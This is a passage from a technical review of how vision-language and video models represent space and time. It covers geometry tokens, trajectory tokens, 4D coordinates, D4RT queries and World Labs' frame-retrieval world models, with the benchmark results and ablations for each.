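With both remedies, geometry raised scores by 2.1 points on each benchmark. Hiding image tokens helped simple fusion on moving scenes but not on still ones. When the model had no geometry, hiding image tokens sharply lowered its scores on moving scenes, which fits the team's explanation.

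GeoSR also scored 7.2 points higher on DSR-Bench than GSM, an earlier model with geometry tokens. But the control without geometry beat GSM by 5.1 points, so most of that lead must have another cause. The evidence for gates is also mixed. Liu and colleagues tried two kinds of gate in GeoAlign, and both scored slightly lower than plain addition (70.7% and 70.2%, against 71.4%). But those gates could adjust only the weight of the geometry, whereas GeoSR's can also reduce the weight of the image.

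### GT-VLM and its matched control

The system that Xun and colleagues introduced in November 2026, GT-VLM, keeps geometry and image tokens separate. It combines Qwen3.5-4B with a frozen VGGT-Ω and makes two kinds of geometry token for each frame. Local tokens combine features from four depths of the encoder at each place in the picture. Global tokens come from the encoder's camera token and its 16 registers. For F frames, each with H rows and W columns of patches, the number of geometry tokens is

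N = F × (17 + ⌈H/c⌉ × ⌈W/c⌉)

where c is the factor by which the system shrinks the local grid in each direction, and the brackets mean rounding up. With a 32 by 32 grid and c = 2, each frame gets 17 + 16 × 16 = 273 geometry tokens.

Each frame's geometry tokens come just before its image tokens. The rotary encoding gives each local geometry token coordinates that match those of the image token for the same spot, which helps the language model connect the two. These coordinates are still positions in the 2D image rather than in the 3D scene.

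Xun and colleagues trained the model on 6.9 million examples, about 80% of them spatial, using only the correct answers as training targets. Their control was Qwen3.5-4B trained on the same examples in the same order, without geometry. The table shows the average score over eight spatial benchmarks and the scores on two of them. Each All-Angles question is about several pictures of one scene.

| Version | Eight-test average | VSI-Bench | All-Angles |
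|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B before this training | 49.5% | 53.6% | 51.3% |
| Control without geometry | 59.6% | 63.3% | 52.0% |
| Local geometry added to image tokens, global tokens separate | 61.6% | 66.6% | 51.7% |
| Separate local tokens, no global tokens | 62.0% | 66.9% | 53.2% |
| GT-VLM: separate local and global tokens | 62.9% | 67.4% | 57.4% |

GT-VLM averages 62.87%, 13.4 points above the original model. Training on the examples accounts for 10.1 of those points and geometry for about 3.3. Every version with geometry beat the control by about 2 points or more, so the benefit probably isn't specific to one design.

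The evidence for keeping the tokens separate is weaker. GT-VLM beat the version that adds local geometry to the image tokens by 1.3 points on average, but more than half of that gain comes from one benchmark, All-Angles. Each version was also trained only once.

This is probably the best evidence so far that explicit geometry still helps a model trained on millions of spatial questions. It isn't evidence for 3D tokens in particular, because VGGT-Ω computes all the geometry from 2D image patches.

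### Zeroed and mismatched geometry

GT-VLM has about a billion more parameters than its control and processes many more tokens, so it might have done better for reasons unrelated to geometry. To test this, Xun and colleagues kept the images and questions the same but replaced the geometry tokens with those from a different room, or set them to zero. With the correct geometry, GT-VLM scored 67.4% on VSI-Bench.

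| Tokens changed | From another room | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| All geometry tokens | 63.5% | 58.5% |
| Local tokens only | 66.6% | 61.1% |
| Global tokens only | 63.3% | 63.3% |

When given another room's geometry, GT-VLM did about as well as the control, which scored 63.3%. This suggests that its advantage comes from information about the particular room, not from its extra size. Zeroing all the tokens lowered the score further, but the model wasn't trained on such input, so part of that drop may come from the unfamiliar input itself.

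The largest loss was on relative direction, where using another room's geometry lowered the score from 80.0% to 70.6%. The score on object size didn't drop, presumably because general knowledge is often enough to answer those questions.

Nearly all the drop in score from mismatched geometry came from the 17 global tokens per frame. Yet the version trained without them scored 66.9%, only half a point below GT-VLM. As in the experiments that removed patch positions, a trained model can depend heavily on a component that another model learns to do without.

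The geometry also slows the model down. For a VSI-Bench question, GT-VLM took 406 milliseconds of processing before the first word of its answer, compared with 147 for the original Qwen3.5. For a typical All-Angles question with two pictures, the input is 681 tokens long, compared with 411 if the model merges local geometry into the image tokens by addition. Shrinking the local grid further (c = 8) reduces the geometry tokens from 273 to 33 and lowers the eight-test average by 1.1 points.

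### Transfer to simulated robots

Xun and colleagues also adapted GT-VLM to control a robot arm. They added the same action module to the original Qwen3.5, the control model and GT-VLM, then trained all three on the same demonstrations. LIBERO is a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and LIBERO-Plus varies conditions such as the lighting, instructions or camera position. RoboTwin is another simulator.

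| Test | Original Qwen3.5 | Control | GT-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 97.7% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| LIBERO-Plus, all changes | 73.1% | 76.9% | 78.7% |
| LIBERO-Plus, changed camera views | 41.65% | 56.97% | 63.91% |
| RoboTwin | 55.5% | 58.7% | 61.5% |

On LIBERO-Plus, GT-VLM beat the control by 1.81 percentage points, or about 180 more successes in 10,030 trials. About 110 of these came from the 1,599 trials with changed camera views. Geometry should help most there, because a robot that has learned where a bowl appears in the picture will reach for the wrong place when the camera moves. GT-VLM did slightly worse than the control with noisy sensors and when the robot's starting position changed. These results come from simulation, and nobody has yet tested GT-VLM on a real robot.

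### A strong model without a geometry encoder

Xun and colleagues compared GT-VLM with other published models on the same eight tests. SenseNova-SI1.5, a newer version of SenseNova-SI, has no geometry encoder but scored 59.28%, ahead of SpatialStack (57.4%), GeoSR (52.8%) and a newer version of Spatial-MLLM (44.7%).

These models differ in too many other ways for us to conclude that geometry tokens don't help. SenseNova-SI1.5 has 7.9 billion parameters and SpatialStack has 5.6 billion. GeoSR builds on Qwen2.5-VL, an older base model than SpatialStack's Qwen3.5. The training data differ even more. The original Spatial-MLLM learned from about 120,000 questions, while the first SenseNova-SI learned from about 8.5 million.

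The same caution applies to GT-VLM's lead of 3.6 points over SenseNova-SI1.5. SPAR-Bench accounts for 2.6 of those points, and GT-VLM trained on about 1.7 million questions from SPAR's training set. On the other seven tests, its average lead is only 1.2 points.

The control is a fairer test of how far patch tokens can go. With 4.5 billion parameters and no geometry, it averaged 59.6%, slightly more than SenseNova-SI1.5 and every other model compared except GT-VLM. Good training data evidently matters more than a geometry encoder, though adding geometry improves results further.

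### Can a language model read the geometry?

GeoSR's results suggest that a model may receive good geometry and fail to use it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GeoReader*, found an extreme case in 3DThinker, a model trained to produce internal vectors that match VGGT's features before it answers. A released first-stage version scored 62.7% on MindCube, and 62.9% when they set those vectors to zero. The vectors may have captured the geometry well, but the answers hardly depended on them.

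GeoReader tries to put geometry into a form that the language model can already interpret. In the first stage, a small network called a Reader turns each picture's camera pose or depth map into a single token. The vision-language model stays frozen and has to describe the geometry in words from this token, for example that the observer moved 0.4 metres to the right and turned left by about 23 degrees. Only the Reader learns, so it has to produce tokens that the frozen model can interpret. In the second stage, the Reader is frozen and the language model learns to answer spatial questions without writing the descriptions.

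Li and colleagues compared several ways of supplying geometry to Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MindCube's 1,050-question test. In this comparison, GeoReader used camera poses from the dataset's annotations, which removes pose-estimation errors.

| What the model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Images only, with the same training questions | 68.6% |
| Tokens from a Reader trained only on answers | 54.7% |
| Descriptions of the geometry in the prompt | 81.0% |
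| VGGT features, merged as in VLM-3R | 86.1% |
| GeoReader | 89.2% |

When the Reader learned only from the answers, the model performed worse than it did with no geometry. After the full training, removing the geometry lowered GeoReader's accuracy to 77.2%, and assigning the camera poses to the wrong pictures lowered it to 63.1%, so the model was clearly using the poses.

The advantage over text suggests that the format of geometric information can matter as well as its presence. However, the VLM-3R method did nearly as well without any descriptions, using features that VGGT computed from the images, so a special reading stage seems useful but not essential.

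The gains are also much smaller in a broader test with geometry estimated by Depth Anything 3. Across six other benchmarks, GeoReader beat a matched control by 2.9 points on questions about sizes, distances and camera movement, and by 0.3 points on the rest.

In *Parsing Visual Latents for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make geometry readable without any training. They took features from VGGT and two ordinary image encoders, CLIP and DINOv3. First they drew the features as greyscale images and showed them to five vision-language models along with the photographs. This changed scores on MMSI-Bench by −2.6 to +0.6 points. This is unsurprising, because a picture of thousands of feature values means little without a way to compare patches.

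Their system, LatentParse, makes those comparisons explicitly. A copy of the vision-language model gets the features but not the photographs. It calls tools that find objects, match patches between views and measure which way the picture's contents moved. The copy then writes a short report, and the original model answers from the photographs and the report. For example, if everything in the picture shifts left, the copy may report that the camera moved or turned right.

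With these reports, Qwen3.8-27B's score on MMSI-Bench rose from 34.4% to 39.5%. Features from the wrong scene lowered it to 33.3%, but reports based on random noise still gave 36.6%, so part of the gain may not come from geometry. Some reports were inconclusive, which favours answers such as "Cannot be determined". In a separate run, the overall improvement was no longer statistically significant without the 68 questions that offered such an answer.

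The evidence is much stronger for questions about the camera, where accuracy rose from 31.4% to 50.6%. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, accuracy fell by 9.7 points. Some reports supported the wrong answer, for instance because a tool had falsely detected an object. Others left out the relation that the question asked about. Supplying geometry can therefore improve one part of a spatial problem while making another part worse.

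### Training with geometry, then removing the encoder

If a vision-language model could learn the geometry itself, it wouldn't need an encoder when it answers. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Learning Geometric Representations from Videos for Spatial Intelligent Multimodal Large Language Models*, built GeoVR on this idea. During training, a frozen network such as VGGT-Ω or Depth Anything 3 acts as a teacher. As well as answering questions, the vision-language model has to match the teacher in four ways:

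- predict each frame's camera position, direction and field of view
- predict the depth of every pixel
- predict one number that converts the scene to metres
- make its internal features similar to the teacher's at several depths

The third target is scale, which video alone doesn't contain. A separate depth network that estimates distances in metres provides the correct scale, S. If Ŝ is the predicted scale, the error is |log(1 + Ŝ) − log(1 + S)|. The logarithm keeps very large scenes from dominating training.

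After training, GeoVR discards the teacher and the parts that made these predictions. The model then works from ordinary video without a geometry encoder, which would slow it down.

GeoVR trains on videos without manual 3D annotations, as Wang and Huang stress, but its teacher learned from 3D labels, so 3D information still enters through the training targets. This approach fits the weakest of the three claims about 3D and needs no 3D tokens.

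It is less clear how GeoVR compares with supplying geometry tokens. In the tests by Xun and colleagues, its 4-billion-parameter version scored 53.6% on VSI-Bench and averaged 37.2% over the eight tests, far below GT-VLM. The two models' training data also differed, so the gap doesn't show that removing the encoder lowered the scores. A fair test would train one base model on the same questions in three ways: without geometry, with geometry as a training target, and with geometry tokens. If using geometry as a training target worked as well as supplying geometry tokens, a model could get the same benefit with only image patches as input.

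## Four-dimensional tokens for moving scenes

Most of the systems so far work on rooms where little moves. Some make errors when objects move, such as counting a chair twice after someone pushes it. GeoSR's geometry tokens added only about two points on questions about moving scenes. Tokens located in space and time might do better, but that depends on why current models fail.

### What models lose when an object disappears

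*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object that vanishes while out of sight. People were almost always right, but most models scored about 50%, the same as guessing. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) reports a similar failure on videos of shuffled cups, where every model tested, including Gemini 3 Pro, scored near chance. Some models noticed only that the cups were moving, while stronger ones listed swaps that never happened. These errors could come from coarse tokens, from too few frames to catch each swap, or from a language model that fails to keep track of the swaps.

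Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, traced one such failure to a particular part of Meta's V-JEPA 2, which uses ordinary two-frame tubelets. The model's encoder turns the visible tubelets into features, and its predictor fills in the features of hidden ones. The researchers made pairs of videos in which a ball enters a region hidden from the model. The ball carries on in one version and vanishes in the other, and they checked which version the prediction resembled more.

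The mid-sized model's prediction initially matched the version with the ball in 92% of 60 scenes, but 0.27 seconds later it matched in none. The smaller and larger models' predictions also stopped matching that version almost immediately. But when most of the remaining picture was also hidden, as in the mid-sized model's original training, its prediction kept matching for 1.1 seconds.

After a box closed over the ball, a simple classifier could tell from the encoder's tokens for the box whether the ball was inside, with 91% to 100% accuracy over the next 3.5 seconds. The same classifier found the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes after half a second, and in none after that. The patch tokens evidently held this information, but the predictor didn't use it.

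Training fixed this without any change to the tokens. After 3,000 training steps on synthetic videos of boxes, which changed only the predictor, the model predicted that the ball was in the box in 100% of scenes, up from at most 17%. The same program rendered the training and test videos, but the rate was still 85% to 97% when the backgrounds came from real video. However, the trained model kept predicting a hidden ball for over a second when later frames showed an empty space.

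The pattern of hidden regions in the training video also affects how a model tracks hidden objects. After more training on natural video with the same part of the picture hidden in every frame, the smallest model learned to follow a hidden moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. When the training also included regions that disappeared partway through the clip, the model predicted that the ball would stop where it had vanished.

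Xie and Alanwar did find one case in which the representation failed. When a real hand closed over a coin, the encoder itself stopped representing the coin, and the classifier's accuracy fell to between 56% and 59%. Training the encoder raised accuracy to between 74% and 85%, again without changing the kind of token.

Data seems to matter for video generators too. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 150 kinds of animated scene, such as balls rolling through tunnels and cups trading places. A model has to generate the second half of a clip from the first. The team fine-tuned Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano on 1.5 million clips without changing its architecture or video tokens, and twenty raters compared its results with those of 13 other models.

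The fine-tuned model came third overall and first among the four models that directly continue a clip, but only eighth on collisions. Its rating implies that it would win about 78% of comparisons with the next best of those four. The ranking leaves out the original Cosmos3-Nano, and the test uses the same 150 kinds of scene as the training.

Two studies of vision-language models also suggest that training helps. *4DP-QA* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about space and motion improved its scores on every other benchmark in the study. *VLM4D* (2025) found that fine-tuning helped with questions about motion, but that reconstructing the scene in four dimensions also helped.

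Scores can improve without a better memory for hidden objects. On the older IntPhys test, the box training raised V-JEPA 2's score from 84.2% to 93.3%, but similar training without boxes raised it to about 94%.

### A ball behind a sofa

Suppose a stationary camera films a ball rolling from left to right behind a sofa. The camera has a focal length of 500 pixels and takes pictures 448 pixels wide. The sofa is 1.5 metres wide and 3 metres away, so it appears 500 × 1.5/3 = 250 pixels wide. The ball is 20 centimetres wide and 4 metres away, and moves at 1 metre per second, which is 125 pixels per second in the picture.

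In a 32-frame clip at 10 frames per second, the sofa hides the ball completely for 18 frames. The ball is last visible 0.95 metres to the left of the camera's axis and next visible 0.95 metres to the right, 1.9 seconds later.

| Format | Tokens | What it makes easy | What the model must still learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame patches | 8,192 | Recognising the ball and the sofa in each frame | That both sightings show one ball |
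| Occupied cells in a space-time grid | 1.28 million | Seeing that the ball's path runs behind the sofa | Which unseen cells contain the ball |
| Trajectories | One for the ball, perhaps 50 for the room | Treating both sightings as one object | Where the ball is while the sofa hides it |

With frame patches, the model only needs to assume that the ball keeps moving across the picture at 125 pixels per second. This correctly predicts that the ball will reappear about 238 pixels to the right. If the camera moves, the model also has to account for that movement.

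The grid takes a lot of memory and computation. A room of 5 by 5 by 2.5 metres contains 500,000 5-centimetre cells, which become 16 million over 32 frames. Keeping only the cells on the floor, walls and ceiling would reduce this to 1.28 million, or 40,000 per frame. Storing stationary surfaces once, rather than in every frame, would bring the total down to a little over 40,000, but the system would first have to work out what is moving. It would also have to mark the space behind the sofa as unknown, because treating it as empty would delete the ball hidden there.

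A trajectory token takes by far the least compute to process, but it relies on tracking software to do the hard part, which is linking sightings of the same object. If the software fails to link two sightings of a ball, it produces two tokens, and the language model may count two balls.

None of these formats contains the ball's position during the 18 hidden frames, because no pixel shows it. The model has to infer the position from how things usually move, and it will be wrong if the ball hits something and stops behind the sofa.

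### AToken's shared grid

Apple's *AToken* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a single encoder for images, video and 3D objects. Each token has a position (t, x, y, z), with one time axis and three space axes. Image tokens vary only in x and y, with t and z set to zero. Video tokens also vary in t, while tokens for 3D objects vary in x, y and z, with t set to zero. The encoder applies rotary position embeddings to all four axes.

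None of these inputs uses all four axes. For video, x and y are the column and row of a patch and z is always zero, so the ball and the sofa would have the same z even though one is a metre behind the other. AToken's format could hold a moving 3D scene, but its training data contains only images, 2D videos and static 3D objects.

Its video tokens are tubelets of 4 frames by 16 × 16 pixels, so our 32 frames of 448 × 448 pixels would make 8 × 28 × 28 = 6,272 tokens. For a 3D object, the system renders views from many angles and assigns their patch features to the occupied cells of a 64 × 64 × 64 grid. That grid has 262,144 cells, but the empty ones produce no tokens.

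Putting everything in one grid reduced accuracy only slightly. AToken classified 82.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 83.4% for SigLIP2, the image encoder from which it started. In the training stage that added 3D objects, the quality of reconstructed video rose from 32.3 to 33.1 decibels on a set of high-resolution clips. The 3D objects may have helped, but that stage also raised the maximum video resolution from 512 to 1,024 pixels, which could explain the gain.

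Lu and colleagues also used AToken as the vision encoder of a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. Replacing the original encoder with AToken raised the score on the general video test Video-MME from 63.9% to 64.5%, but lowered the score on LongVideoBench from 62.5% to 60.6%. Their ablation study compares model sizes. The smaller model got worse at reconstructing images when video was added to the training, while the larger one improved. The study doesn't compare position encodings, so we don't know whether the fourth axis itself helps.

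### One token per trajectory

*One Trajectory, One Token* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes TrajViT, which replaces patches with tokens for moving parts of objects. TrajViT first picks key frames where new objects are likely to appear. One network divides each key frame into segments, and another follows those segments through the next frames. If a segment at the end of one stretch of video overlaps enough with a segment at the start of the next, TrajViT joins them.

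For each trajectory, TrajViT averages the visual features inside the segment in every frame and records the box around it. A small attention module condenses each of these two sequences into a vector, and TrajViT adds the two vectors to form the token. Because the boxes are in image coordinates, the token covers two spatial dimensions plus time, recording how something moved across the image but not how far away it was.

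TrajViT's token count depends mostly on how much is in the scene, not on the video's length. On its training videos, TrajViT needed about a tenth as many tokens as a standard video transformer. When both encoders were connected to the same language model, TrajViT scored 5.2 points higher on average across six sets of video questions and used about one-eighteenth of the computation to answer them.

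An ablation with smaller models shows that segmentation and tracking both matter. On Something-Something V2, which tests recognition of actions such as pushing or dropping things, ordinary patches scored 17.2%. Segments without tracking scored 16.4%, tracked patches without segments scored 19.3%, and the full method scored 22.7%.

A control with the same modules as TrajViT learned to merge patches without using trajectories. It did worse than ordinary patches on all three tests of action recognition, so TrajViT's benefit doesn't come just from having fewer tokens. But TrajViT also uses two networks pretrained to find and follow objects. As with geometry tokens, part of the gain may come from that pretraining.

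The successor, *TrajTok* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), learns to group pixels as the rest of the model trains and no longer needs separate segmentation and tracking networks when it runs. It divides a 16-frame clip into at most 128 trajectories, whereas standard tubelets give 1,568 tokens. The table compares versions that the team trained on the same videos and images. Kinetics-400 is another test of action recognition.

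| Test | Tubelets | TrajViT | TrajTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 54.2% | 55.3% | 59.1% |
| Something-Something V2 | 46.3% | 45.7% | 48.7% |
| ImageNet (single pictures) | 69.4% | 68.1% | 67.2% |

Zheng and colleagues also report that TrajViT's lead over tubelets shrank a lot as the training set grew from 1 million to 8 million videos, while TrajTok kept its lead. We would expect this from Sutton's bitter lesson, since TrajViT's fixed rules helped most when data was scarce and the learned version scaled better. The result also fits the weaker reading of Li's claim, which is that more structured tokens make learning more efficient.

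Trajectory tokens helped a vision-language model most with long videos. The TrajTok version processed 128 frames and scored 8.8 points higher on LongVideoBench than a version with patches, which could fit only 32 frames. Using coarser patches to fit 128 frames didn't improve most of the patch version's long-video scores. Results were mixed on short videos.

None of these tests measures whether a model can locate a hidden object. The TrajTok paper also reports that the model sometimes overlooks very small objects, so it may miss our ball. At TrajTok's input width of 224 pixels, the ball is about 12 pixels wide, and only 3 cells wide on the map that TrajTok uses to group pixels.

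### Adding time to room coordinates

LLaVA-3D labelled each patch with its position in the room, and *LLaVA-4D* (Zhou and Lee, 2025) adds the time. The system estimates camera poses and depth from videos that show a scene from several viewpoints, then calculates coordinates (x, y, z, t) for each part of the picture. It strengthens the time signal where there is motion, to help the model tell moving objects from the background.

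The system also splits the visual features into two parts, one from comparing different views at the same moment and the other from comparing successive frames of the same view. An attention module then combines both parts with the coordinates. The image encoder cuts each 336 by 336 pixel image into 576 patches, so 32 images give 18,432 patch vectors before any compression. The system therefore lacks the savings of trajectory tokens.

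Zhou and Lee built their own benchmark, Chat4D, which asks where and when things happen. They trained versions of the model with different coordinates:

| Coordinates | Finds the right place | Finds the right time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 46.8% |
| Position only | 53.4% | 47.0% |
| Time only | 48.5% | 52.7% |
| Position and time | 58.9% | 54.6% |

Adding position mostly helped with places, and adding time mostly helped with times. Adding both raised accuracy on places by 11.7 points, more than the sum of their separate gains.

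The benchmark favours this design, though. Its instructions can include coordinates, which the model encodes in the same way as the coordinates on the patches. A version without coordinates on its patches has no easy way to match the coordinates in an instruction to the right patches, much as with LLaVA-3D on Scan2Cap. As with SR-3D, the comparison shows that coordinates help but not that they have to be in the tokens. Zhou and Lee also report that the model struggles with fast-moving objects, because motion blur weakens the features.

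### D4RT and its queries

Google DeepMind's D4RT produces 4D output from flat video tokens. Zhang, Le Moing and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Reconstructing Dynamic Scenes One D4RT at a Time*, trained it on clips of 48 frames at 256 by 256 pixels. It cuts them into tubelets of 2 frames by 16 × 16 pixels, which makes 24 × 16 × 16 = 6,144 tokens. An encoder similar to VGGT's processes the whole clip once. A much smaller decoder then answers queries of the form

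q = (u, v, t_src, t_tgt, t_cam)

The first three numbers specify a point by its pixel column u and row v in frame t_src, with u and v given as fractions of the picture's width and height. The decoder predicts where that point is in space at the time of frame t_tgt, in the coordinates of the camera at frame t_cam.

In the first frame of our example, the ball is 194 pixels left of centre, at column 30 of 448, so u is about 0.07. The query (0.07, v, 1, 16, 1) is for that point's position at frame 16, measured from the first camera position. In that frame, the ball's centre is 5 centimetres left of the camera's axis and 4 metres away, behind the sofa. The point turns with the ball as it rolls, so the right answer is within 10 centimetres of that centre. Like VGGT, D4RT gives such positions only up to an unknown scale.

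Setting all three times to the same frame gives a pixel's depth, and changing t_tgt step by step gives the point's path. To find how the camera moved between two frames, the system gets the positions of the same points in both cameras' coordinates and calculates the shift and rotation between the two sets.

The table shows errors on the animated film Sintel, so lower is better. SpatialTrackerV2 follows points in 3D by repeatedly refining its estimates. π³ is the network that GR3D used.

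| System | Depth | Camera position | 3D points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 0.318 | 0.168 | 1.582 |
| SpatialTrackerV2 | 0.209 | 0.126 | 1.375 |
| π³ | 0.241 | 0.086 | 1.139 |
| D4RT | 0.171 | 0.065 | 0.768 |

D4RT outperforms the alternatives on some tests but not all. When following points in a fixed set of coordinates in driving videos, it placed 37.3% of them within the error limit, averaged over several limits, compared with 20.5% for the best alternative. On ADT, another set of videos, it scored 31.9%, slightly below SpatialTrackerV2's 33.6%.

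D4RT recovers camera poses at more than 200 frames per second, about nine times faster than VGGT. It can follow 550 points at 60 frames per second, compared with 29 points for SpatialTrackerV2. Following every pixel still takes a lot of computation. A 48-frame clip would need 48 × 256 × 256 × 48 = 151 million queries, though skipping pixels that an earlier path has already covered makes the process 5 to 15 times faster. *FastD4RT* (Bi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes D4RT about five times faster without retraining by querying fewer points and interpolating the rest.

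Each query also includes the 9-by-9-pixel patch around the chosen point. In an ablation with a smaller model, adding this patch cut the error in camera position from 0.173 to 0.091 and the error in depth from 0.366 to 0.302.

D4RT is strong evidence that a model can recover a moving 3D scene without 4D tokens. As with VGGT, the 3D information came from the training targets. D4RT also takes the whole clip as input, so it can use the ball's reappearance to work out where the ball was behind the sofa. Queries are limited to times within the clip, and the tracking tests score visible points. We therefore can't learn much from D4RT's results about predicting where a hidden ball will come out.

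### Deforming objects and liquids

A ball is an easy case because it keeps its shape. A dancer's arms and legs move in different directions, so one token for the whole body has to compress all of that motion. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this compression is why TrajViT did slightly worse than tubelets on Something-Something V2, where simple scenes produce few tokens. TrajTok can use up to four tokens per trajectory, but with V-JEPA 2 features this raised accuracy on that test only from 74.6% to 75.1%.

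TrajViT's tracking also sometimes splits one object into two trajectories, often when the object's appearance changes a lot. The TrajViT paper reports that this rarely hurt performance, and a new token may even describe the changed object better. The split would matter more for counting, because the object could be counted twice.

Liquids are probably the hardest case for trajectories. If someone pours water from a jug into two glasses, one object becomes two, and no rule for joining segments is obviously right. D4RT's queries don't require defining objects, but clear water has few distinct points to follow, and reflections on its surface move differently from the water.

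A grid can represent the pouring without a definition of what counts as one object, because its cells fill and empty. But cells with 5-centimetre sides are nearly as wide as a glass, and shrinking them to 1 centimetre would put 62.5 million cells in each frame, or 2 billion in the 32-frame clip. A sparse grid would still have about a million surface cells per frame. With ordinary patches, nobody has to choose a cell size or define an object, but the model has to learn from examples that the water leaving the jug is the same water that fills the glasses.

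## World Labs: explicit 3D scenes and frames placed in space

World Labs, Li's company, hasn't settled on 3D tokens. In October and November 2025, it released two systems, Marble and RTFM (Real-Time Frame Model). Marble builds an explicit 3D scene, while RTFM generates a sequence of 2D frames without building one. Atlas, released in September 2026, can do both. All three mainly generate views of a world rather than answer questions about it, so they are better evidence about memory than about tasks such as counting chairs.

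### Marble keeps one scene for every view

Marble turns text, pictures, video or a rough spatial sketch into a scene of Gaussian splats. World Labs says Marble also produces collision meshes, which a physics engine can use to detect when objects touch. According to *Generated, Editable Virtual Spaces*, most models of this kind generate a space only as the user moves through it, whereas users can export and modify Marble's worlds.

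The network produces the splats before anyone explores the scene, and a renderer then draws every view from them. Suppose the splats for the back of a chair lie at (2, 4.5, 1.1), the position computed earlier from two photographs. The renderer uses that position whichever way the camera faces, and will still use it an hour later because the file hasn't changed. Mistakes also stay in the file, so if Marble gives the chair three legs, it has three legs from every side.

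### What it would cost to remember every frame

World Labs' *RTFM* (2025) describes a diffusion transformer that works with images alone. It takes one or more images of a scene and predicts each new frame from earlier ones. It stores the world as the keys and values that attention computes from those frames. The model learned to draw reflections and shadows by seeing them in video, without programmed rules. In the same post, World Labs endorses Sutton's bitter lesson, though its Marble model outputs the kind of hand-designed 3D format that RTFM avoids.

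The difficulty is the number of tokens. World Labs estimates that generating 4K video at 60 frames per second with standard methods would take over 100,000 tokens per second, or about 1,667 per frame. A 4K frame has 3,840 × 2,160 = 8.3 million pixels, so each token would cover about 5,000 pixels, or a square of roughly 70 by 70. Qwen2.5-VL's tokens each cover a square of 28 by 28 pixels, which would bring the total to about 635,000 per second. World Labs evidently assumed strong compression in its estimate.

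At 100,000 tokens per second, an hour of video produces 360 million tokens. World Labs says keeping a world consistent for an hour would need a context of well over 100 million tokens, which it considers neither feasible nor affordable on today's hardware. Relating one new frame's 1,667 tokens to 360 million earlier ones would involve about 600 billion token pairs for a sixtieth of a second of video. Cambrian-S already failed on hour-long videos with less than a thousandth as many tokens.

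### Fetching old frames by location

RTFM avoids this problem by giving every frame a camera pose. To generate a view, it retrieves stored frames from near that view's pose and uses them as context. World Labs calls this "context juggling" because the model uses different frames in different parts of the world, according to Radiance Fields' *World Labs Announces RealTime Frame Model (RTFM)*.

For illustration, suppose the system retrieves 20 frames each time. The table compares this with two ways of using the frames in chronological order, all at one hour into the session.

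| What the model uses for each new frame | Stored frames used | Tokens | Token pairs per new frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from the past hour | 216,000 | 360 million | 600 billion |
| The last 10 seconds | 600 | 1 million | 1.7 billion |
| 20 frames from nearby | 20 | 33,000 | 56 million |

Retrieval by location cuts the number of token pairs by a factor of about 10,800 compared with using the whole hour. It also keeps older frames available that a 10-second window would drop. If a user looks at a chair, explores other rooms for ten minutes and comes back, 36,000 frames have gone by. The chair is no longer in the window, but it can still be retrieved from the frames stored near the user's position.

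The search itself takes little compute. A pose takes seven numbers, three for position and four for rotation, so the poses for an hour of video come to about 1.5 million numbers, which the system can compare without running the transformer on any picture. The system could also store fewer frames. If it kept one for every half metre in each direction and every 30 degrees of turn, a room of 5 by 5 metres would need 10 × 10 × 12 = 1,200 frames, or 2 million tokens, and another hour of video in the same room would add none.

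Deciding which frames count as near is harder. Suppose the user wants to look north from (1.5, 1) towards the chair at (2, 4.5). One stored frame looks north from (1, 0.5), about 0.7 metres away, and shows the chair. A second frame looks south from the same spot and shows only a wall. A third looks east from (0, 4), which is 3.4 metres away, and shows the chair from the side. A system that ranked frames only by distance would pick the second frame before the third, even though the second doesn't show the chair. Comparing directions would reject the second frame but might also reject the third. To choose well, the system needs to know roughly what each camera could see, including whether a wall blocked its view, which depends on the scene's geometry.

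World Labs describes the poses as a weak prior, a much milder inductive bias than splats. They place the frames in a three-dimensional space, but the model doesn't have to predict the shape of anything in it. However, nothing forces the stored frames to be consistent with each other. If RTFM generates the unseen back of a bookcase twice, from different sides, its stored frames may show two different bookcases, whereas splats would hold only one.

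Indexing frames by time can also make them hard to retrieve, even when the system has kept them. *WorldTrace* (2026) reports that video world models stop retrieving old frames reliably once a session runs longer than the clips in their training. The rotary encoding then produces time gaps larger than any in the training data, such as 600 frames for a model trained on 200-frame clips. *WorldTrace* gives its compressed memories artificial time positions within the range used in training. This improved recall by 32.6% over a same-sized window of recent frames, without retraining the video model.

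This suggests another benefit of poses, since two cameras at the same height in a 5 by 5 metre room can't be more than about 7.1 metres apart, however long the session lasts. But *WorldTrace* also shows that a system's recall can improve considerably without any 3D information, so better recall alone doesn't show that memory has to be spatial.

The system also needs to record when it stored each frame, because if someone moves the sofa, the poses don't show which frames are out of date.

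### Atlas combines frames with depth

World Labs pretrained Atlas from scratch on text, images, video and 3D. Like RTFM, it is a diffusion transformer that generates new views from earlier ones, and each image in its context has a position in space. A user can place two unrelated pictures a few metres apart, and Atlas will generate a hallway or doorway that joins them. It can produce up to a minute of 1440p video along a camera path that the user specifies exactly.

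Atlas can also produce explicit 3D scenes. Rubloff explains in *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas* that the model works with both image frames and depth maps. The back-projection formula converts each depth map into points in space. Atlas then fills the gaps in the resulting point cloud to turn it into a scene of splats.

In a Hacker News discussion that johnsutor (2026) started, Johnson added that many results in the company's announcement are frames with no explicit 3D behind them. He wrote that Atlas can keep a scene consistent without a point cloud or splats, and that it outputs explicit 3D for users who need it. The head of the Atlas project wrote that the model's context is limited in length, as with language models, but that context juggling can extend it.

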